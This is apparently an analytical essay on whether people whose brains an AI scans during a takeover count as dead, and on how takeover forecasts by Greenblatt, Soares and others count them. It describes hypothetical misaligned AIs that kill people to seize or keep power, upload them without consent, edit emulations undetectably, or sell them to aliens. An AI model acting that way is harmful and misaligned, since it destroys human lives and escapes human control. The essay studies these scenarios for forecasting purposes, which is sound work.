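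The main question described a hypothetical elderly patient with a healthy mind who had asked for preservation. A team preserved the patient within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies then showed that the brain was intact down to the synapses and important molecules. The doctors estimated the probability that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that reviving the patient might be possible, "even in the distant future". Their median estimate was 25.5%. On a more general question, 27.9% of the doctors found some form of revival plausible and 47% found it implausible.

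The doctors gave estimates for a perfectly preserved brain, so the estimate for a real patient should be lower. The information could also survive without anybody ever using it, so the estimate is not a forecast that anyone will wake up. The doctors did not consider a patient who exists only as data. The invitation's title mentioned preservation, which may have attracted people already interested in the idea. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but it isn't clear whether learning about it makes people more confident or confident people read more about it.

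Many of the doctors were willing to act on a small chance. The survey described a patient who has chosen assisted dying and wants preservation to begin after they lose consciousness but before their heart stops. Of the doctors, 44.3% thought this should be legal and 28.8% thought it shouldn't.

### A dried tardigrade and a set of drawings

The best reason to think Ruth isn't dead is that other living things can stop completely and start again, so being inactive isn't enough to make something dead. Clinics freeze human embryos and later thaw them. Tardigrades, tiny animals with eight legs, can dry out until biologists detect no metabolism, and revive when wet. The cooled surgical patients described earlier are another example, and the Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death* mentions one whose temperature fell to 9 °C.

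A person who is stored but never run may not be alive. The philosopher Cody Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, argues that a dried tardigrade is neither alive nor dead. In his view, being alive means using matter and energy to maintain oneself, and dying means losing the capacity to do so. The tardigrade isn't maintaining itself, but it still could. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, thinks the same would be true of a human being in suspended animation. Nobody can yet put a whole person into that state. According to *Structural brain preservation*, biologists can't even freeze and revive an organ as large as a heart.

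Gilmore's view doesn't help Ruth much, as another of his examples shows. A bacterium called Beta is frozen and could resume its life if thawed. While it is frozen, something breaks up its chromosome and many of its proteins, so that it would now rot if thawed. Very advanced technology could probably repair it, but Gilmore thinks Beta died when the damage happened, just as a car that won't start is broken even if a mechanic could fix it. If he is right, Merkle's fallen computer is broken too, and a person can be dead even if they could in principle be repaired.

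A chemically fixed brain is much like Beta, because it can't work again without extraordinary repairs. A brain record, which resembles a complete set of drawings of the car, is even less like a tardigrade.

Suppose the AI had made Ruth's record without harming her, and she had gone on living. Nobody would have called the record a living person. If a robot then killed her, the record would not change, so it is hard to see how it could keep her alive. A supporter of Merkle could answer that the record isn't alive, and that Ruth is merely not dead. But that makes "not dead" mean little more than "possible to bring back".

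The supporter could also point out that a frozen embryo needs a womb, much as a record needs a computer. But the embryo builds its own body once it has food and shelter, whereas the AI would have to turn Ruth's images into a working model before it could run anything. An emulation that the AI has already built and then paused is a harder case. It needs only power, so it is more like the dried tardigrade, at least for people who accept that the running emulation would be Ruth.

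Andrade and Campo Redondo consider a related objection, that printing St Augustine's *Confessions* doesn't keep him in existence. They reply that the book leaves out most of his life and can't do what an intelligent being does. A full brain record would overcome the first problem, but it still couldn't do what an intelligent being does until someone ran it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) offers a better description of Ruth's state. It describes a machine that takes a man apart, stores his atoms and later puts them back exactly as they were. Even if the same man comes out, he wasn't alive while his atoms were in storage. The machine has brought him back from the dead, whereas thawing an embryo only revives something that never died. Similarly, Ruth is dead while her record sits in the archive, but she might not stay dead. Merkle's criterion is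 still important on this description because it marks the point after which nobody could recover her memories and character, but a person can be recoverable without being alive.

### When did Ruth die?

If dying means losing the ability to live without major repairs, Ruth died on the day of the takeover, whatever happened to her record afterwards. Under Merkle's criterion, the date of her death can be very different.

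Suppose that the AI encrypts Ruth's record and nobody can decode it. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, an online post, distinguishes two ways of encrypting stored brain states. An ordinary cipher uses a short key. If the AI loses the key, recovering the record may require trying every possible key, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. If each guess erased a single bit at the present temperature of space, trying them all would use the energy output of every star in the reachable universe for more than two years. A real guess would erase many more bits, though better methods might need fewer guesses. But only one key gives a sensible result, so the information still exists, and Ruth isn't dead by Merkle's criterion.

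The other method is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the record. Without the pad, the encrypted file could equally well decode into any brain record of the same length, so it contains no information about Ruth. She would therefore die when the AI deleted the last copy of the pad, even though the pad is only random data and the encrypted record would be unchanged.

If no robot had reached Ruth and her body had burned, Merkle would call this a clear case of death. But as far as physicists know, the basic laws of nature don't erase information, so someone could in principle work out what her brain had been like from the exact state of the ash, smoke and heat. If "in principle" means only that no law of physics forbids it, perhaps nobody has ever died. Merkle seems to mean something narrower, since he relies on the ultimate limits of technology. Some of the fire's heat escapes into space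 as infrared light, and nothing sent after it could catch up, so on that reading Ruth would be dead soon after the fire.

Whether a person is dead has no definite answer if their stored record is missing a tenth of the synapses. Suppose, for illustration, that each memory depends on 1,000 synapses and stays readable if at least 800 survive. If the gaps are scattered at random, each memory loses about 100 synapses, give or take 10, and practically all memories stay readable. If the missing tenth is a single block, some memories lose every synapse. But a living patient can lose a good deal of brain tissue to a stroke without dying, so even the second record might preserve enough for the person to count as alive.

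In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that death might be a matter of degree for beings with backups. He imagines a conscious robot, Shriya, who dies while parachuting and is restored from a backup. If the backup is five months old, her loss is something like losing a few months of memory, but if it dates from when she was five, the loss is much more like death. Critics of similar ideas in medicine say that it would be confusing to tell people that their grandmother is partly dead. It would be confusing, but when a stored record is badly damaged, "partly dead" may be the most accurate description available.

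Suppose the AI keeps a perfect record for a million years and then deletes it. By Merkle's criterion, Ruth dies that day unless a forgotten copy survives on a distant spacecraft. Gilmore would object that whether something dies depends on what happens inside it. If a boulder is about to crush a dried tardigrade, the animal dies when the boulder lands, even if it was already impossible to save several seconds earlier. It would be strange if Ruth's life could end because a computer she had never been near was damaged.

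### What does she lose?

Ruth's date of death matters less to her than what she misses. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because we no longer exist once we are dead. Thomas Nagel replied in a 1970 essay that something can be bad for us because it deprives us of good things. Later philosophers developed this into the deprivation account, which compares the total good and bad in a person's actual life with the total they would have had if they hadn't died. If Ruth would have had 40 more good years, her death deprives her of those years.

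A record that nobody runs adds nothing to her total. If the AI keeps it for ever, Ruth loses exactly as much as a neighbour whose brain burned. The record is worth something to her only because the AI might run it. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *s* the chance that the emulation would be conscious and would be Ruth, and *Z* the number of good years it would have. The record then gives her back, on average,

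*p* × *s* × *Z* years.

The table uses 0.35 for *s*, which combines the made-up figures from the start of this report, 0.7 for consciousness and 0.5 for identity.

| Chance that the AI runs her | 40 good years | 1,000 good years | 100,000 good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 175 years | 17,500 years |
| 1% | 7 weeks | 3.5 years | 350 years |
| 1 in a million | 7 minutes | 3 hours | 13 days |

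If there is a 1% chance that the AI runs her for another 40 years, the record makes up for very little of what she lost in the takeover. With the same chance of 100,000 years, the record is worth more on average than the life she lost, though there is still a 99% chance that she gets nothing. This assumes the years are good. If the AI is as likely to give her terrible years as good ones, the record is worth nothing on average, and if it mostly runs people in unpleasant experiments, she would be better off without a record.

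Running Ruth might not make up for everything. Some philosophers think it is bad for us when our wishes aren't fulfilled, whether or not we notice. If she wanted to see her daughter grow up, waking a million years later wouldn't give her that.

Leaving Ruth in storage may not harm her beyond the harm of killing her. Missing out on something good isn't always a misfortune, since nobody seems to be harmed by not being a genius. Nagel suggested that losing a possibility may be a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic. If the AI was never likely to run Ruth, leaving her file alone adds little to the harm it did by killing her. If it had planned to wake her next week and then decided not to, she has lost a great deal.

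Waiting in the archive does not itself harm Ruth. A file can't be well or badly off, so a million years there are no worse for her than an afternoon.

### Is deleting a record killing?

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg recalls turning off his office computer one evening and realising that he was also deleting a neural network. Hardly anyone would call that killing. Deleting the last good record of Ruth is more serious, because it kills her by Merkle's criterion or, if she is already dead, makes her death permanent.

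The deprivation account measures the harm the same way in both cases. If there was a 1% chance that the AI would run the record, and the emulation would have had 1,000 good years, deleting it deprives Ruth of 3.5 years on average, as in the table. If nobody would ever have run it, deleting it deprives her of nothing, even if it counts as killing. The number of copies also matters, because deleting one of ten identical files hardly changes the chance that one will be run.

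Schwitzgebel thinks deletion can wrong someone even when it makes no difference. If a villain secretly deletes Shriya's backup while she is alive, he has put her at risk, even if she never needs it. Schwitzgebel compares this to reckless endangerment. Ruth has no living body, so erasing her only record would be considerably worse, provided there was a real chance that someone would run it.

It is harder to say what anyone owes to people in storage. A record feels and wants nothing, so it doesn't have interests as an animal does. But Ruth had wishes, and many people believe in keeping promises to the dead and carrying out their wills. Philosophers already debate, in papers such as *Deletion as second death*, whether erasing a dead person's social media pages could harm that person. Anyone who accepts that it could has a much stronger reason to protect a brain record than to protect those pages.

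Merkle points out that calling someone dead has a social purpose, since it ends other people's duty to look after them. If stored people aren't dead, somebody still has that duty, which would at least include maintaining the archive and might include reviving them. But the duty doesn't have to depend on whether they count as dead. If an AI killed Ruth and could easily restore her, it would have a strong reason to do so, as compensation.

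In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly suggest preserving copies of early AIs, so that people can restrict them now for safety and compensate them later. An AI that killed people because it was afraid of them could use the same reasoning to justify storing them and compensating them later. Bostrom and Shulman also think that an emulation can count as survival, like waking from a coma, in which case the compensation would go to the person who was killed. If they are wrong, it would go to someone else, and the AI could never repay Ruth.

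Some people would not want to come back. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post imagines a "Do Not Restore" order, like the orders hospital patients sign to refuse resuscitation. The AI might owe deletion to someone who had signed one. Almost nobody alive today has left such instructions, so the AI would have to guess, though it could in principle run each person briefly and ask.

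## Should forecasts of AI takeover count stored humans as dead?

In September 2025 Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that the chance of literal human extinction would be about 25%. Both figures depend on whether he counts people like Ruth, whose brains an AI has scanned, as dead, so someone who expected the AI to do exactly the same things could give quite different numbers.

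His notes for Redwood Research build the estimates from three causes of death.

| Cause | How many people it kills | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth wrecks the human habitat | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | About 25% on average, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | 5% |
| The AI wants people dead, or drastically altered | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

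The extinction figures add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

Greenblatt thinks people probably shouldn't act very differently if they expect an AI takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25%, because humanity would lose control of its future either way.

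### What Greenblatt counts as a death

In footnotes, Greenblatt counts a person with a living body as dead if the AI has, without their informed consent, made them into someone extremely different or changed them in a way they would consider as bad as death. A person whose body is gone may still count as alive, because uploading isn't death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. If they would reject it on reflection, it counts as death, even if they object only to what happens to them afterwards. Greenblatt would count Ruth as dead even if her emulation were conscious and objecting that she never consented.

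He uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead by these rules, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. The AI doesn't avert extinction by later simulating humans who have no real causal connection to anyone now living. He doesn't call it extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

The footnotes don't mention records that nobody runs. When a reader raised this in the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agreed that a paused upload counts as a death if nobody ever restarts it. He added that he expected an AI with any motive at all to run its uploads, since doing so would take so little.

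He had used a different rule in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. There he gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. He didn't count freezing everyone's brains and reviving them later as killing, and he didn't say whether people would have to approve. Those figures imply a 33% chance of extinction, which isn't directly comparable with the 25% from 2025 because the two forecasts use different definitions.

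In the discussion of his 2025 notes, Greenblatt put the chance that industrial growth would kill most people at about 35%, up from about 25%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

### Agreeing under pressure

The rule about reflection is hard to apply when an AI controls the choices. One commenter imagined an AI that left people with three options: death, a basic life in a shelter, or life as an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. The commenter thought most people would choose the upload on reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". With their present beliefs, most people would consider uploading closer to death than survival. An AI might also upload people without asking, on the grounds that it knew what they would want after a month's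 thought.

Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared about people would naturally avoid uploading anyone who regarded uploading as death, if it had a better option. Keeping them physically alive would take few extra resources. He also said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

It is also unclear who should do the reflecting. Once Ruth's body is gone, the obvious person to ask is her emulation. If the emulation isn't Ruth, its contentment shows only that someone else is glad to exist. An AI could also make any emulation content by editing it. Greenblatt's rule against drastic alteration would cover large edits, but an outsider might have no way to detect them.

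### Soares's reply

Soares answered Greenblatt in 2025. He thought they agreed on the main point, that a superintelligence outside human control would ruin the future permanently and leave humans as something like zoo animals at best. But he expected most ways of backing people up and selling them to aliens to include a step that most people would call death, which in Ruth's case is the robot killing her.

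Soares also thought the ordinary concept of death becomes unclear in these cases. The AI might sell several copies of the same person, the copies might not start running until billions of years later, or the aliens might distort people's minds before restoring them. He regarded all this as a tangent. He was happy to acknowledge that some people think such sales are likely, but he found them too exotic, and too much like death, to need a caveat when he warns the public about the basic danger.

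His remark about the killing step supports leaving the caveat out, since the words in a warning should mean what its audience takes them to mean. His remark about the unclear concept supports it less well, because if nobody can say whether a stored person is dead, "everyone will die" isn't clearly true either. How much the omission matters depends largely on how likely the storage is. A 1% chance hardly needs a mention in a short warning, but a 30% chance probably does.

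### Is "everyone will die" misleading?

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, had pressed Soares on this in 2023. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares has the opposite priorities. If some form of survival is likely, Shulman said, telling people they will almost certainly be killed would be "deceptive rhetoric", because it would frighten them into supporting a cause that Soares favours mostly for other reasons. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

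Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since every future he found plausible involved death as he understood it. He accepted that "exotic afterlives" were possible, including restoration by aliens, but pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still don't mention it when they warn their friends about lethal dangers.

The comparison works fairly well for brain records, since nobody adds "unless there is a heaven" to a warning sign at the edge of a cliff. It doesn't work for people who never die, who were mainly the people Shulman had in mind. He said he was thinking of an AI that leaves humanity a small share of the resources, perhaps because someone might trade for human survival. Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the Solar System, but he thought that outcome unlikely. So they mostly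 disagreed about what an AI would do. Stored records would help Shulman's argument only if someone ran them and the result counted as survival.

The same confusion came up in a 2024 discussion of how MIRI communicates with the public. One commenter noted that people who say an AI might not kill literally everyone can mean very different things. Some imagine brain data kept on a hard drive until someone buys it, while others imagine a violent coup whose survivors live fairly normal lives on Earth under some AI surveillance. The commenter expected the average person to find the hard drive scenario much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

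Another participant thought that most reasonable people would treat brain scans at the mercy of a cruel AI as equivalent to "everyone will be killed (or worse)". A critic replied that this is a different claim from "everyone will be killed". The critic said that reasonable listeners will ask whether an AI would really kill everyone, and that potential allies will avoid an organisation that can't defend its answer.

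None of them had evidence about what the public thinks. The commenter who questioned Greenblatt about consent suggested an online poll. Philosophers call uploading death twice as often as they call it survival, but they may not be typical. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo, so the caveat might make the warning worse for them.

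### One forecast under three rules

An invented forecast shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose a takeover has four possible outcomes, with the probabilities in the table. The last three columns show how many percentage points each outcome adds to the expected share of people who die.

| Outcome | Probability | All scans are death | Only scans never run are death | No scan is death |
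|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people live on, but a fifth die and leave no record | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone dies and the AI keeps no records | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The AI scans everyone, ending their lives, and never runs the records | 20% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The AI scans everyone, ending their lives, and runs all the records | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected share of people who die | | 60% | 50% | 30% |
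| Chance of extinction | | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The expected share of deaths halves from left to right, and the chance of extinction falls by more than half, although the AI does the same things in each column. Someone who holds the biological view of identity would use the rule that counts every scan as a death. The *AI 2027* footnote tentatively suggests, with the word "arguably", the rule that counts no scan as a death.

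Under Greenblatt's rule, the expected share of deaths is 55% if half of the people whom the AI runs as uploads would accept being run that way on reflection. The chance of extinction is 40%, because his definition requires everyone to be dead, and even one upload who would accept it counts as alive.

The choice of rule matters much less if scanning is unlikely. Suppose the AI has only a 2% chance of scanning everyone and never running them and a 1% chance of scanning and running them, while the chance that it keeps no records rises to 47%. The three rules then give 60%, 59% and 57%. Greenblatt's own forecast is probably closer to this case, since he expects an AI that wants to preserve people to keep most of them physically alive. The rule would determine almost the whole result for someone who thinks survival would nearly always take the form of stored data.

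A forecaster could try to avoid choosing by treating survival as uncertain. With the earlier made-up 35% chance that a running emulation is conscious and is the original person, the table gives 56.5% expected deaths. But a reader couldn't tell how much of that number came from the forecaster's view about AI and how much from their view about personal identity.

### What a forecast needs to say

Existing forecasts use incompatible rules. One prediction market on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so it would resolve as though humanity were extinct if everyone had become an upload by then. Another market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, counts non-biological successors as part of humanity if biological humans "voluntarily turned into" them. Under that wording, humanity would be extinct if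 an AI scanned everyone by force, but not if it persuaded everyone to volunteer. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether survival as an upload requires consent, and whether approval afterwards is enough.

A forecast also has to specify whether anyone runs the records, and how many people they run. Suppose the AI in the table scans everyone but runs only 10,000 people. If scanned people count as dead only when their scans are never run, the expected share of deaths goes back up from 50% to almost exactly 60%, while the chance of extinction stays at 40%. The same problem arises with living survivors. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, groups outright extinction with an AI keeping a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions. He expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, and thinks it would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them.

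These forecasts also need a deadline. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, so the catastrophe has to be that it happens too early. Greenblatt sets a limit of 300 years for extinction but none for his estimate that half of people die, and in 2026 a reader asked what period that estimate covered. Stored people make any deadline hard to apply, because a judge in year 300 might find an archive of records that nobody has run yet, some of which will run in year 301. If a record counts as a death only when nobody ever runs it, the judge can't settle the forecast until someone has run the records or the archive is gone.

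Even a forecast that covers all this may not be comparable with others. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers extinction from any cause, and about 1,800 forecasters have put the chance at 1%. Greenblatt's 25% assumes that a takeover has already happened. If both used the same definition and extinction followed a takeover quickly, both figures could be right only if the chance of a takeover before 2100 were at most 4%.

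The invented forecast could omit any rule about what counts as death. It would instead list what happens, on average, to the people alive at the time if misaligned AIs take over: 40% go on living in their own bodies, 30% die without a record, 20% exist only as records that nobody has run after 300 years, and 10% have emulations running by then, most without having agreed to it. Readers who count every scan as death can add the last three figures to get 60%, while those who count no scan as death can use the 30% alone.
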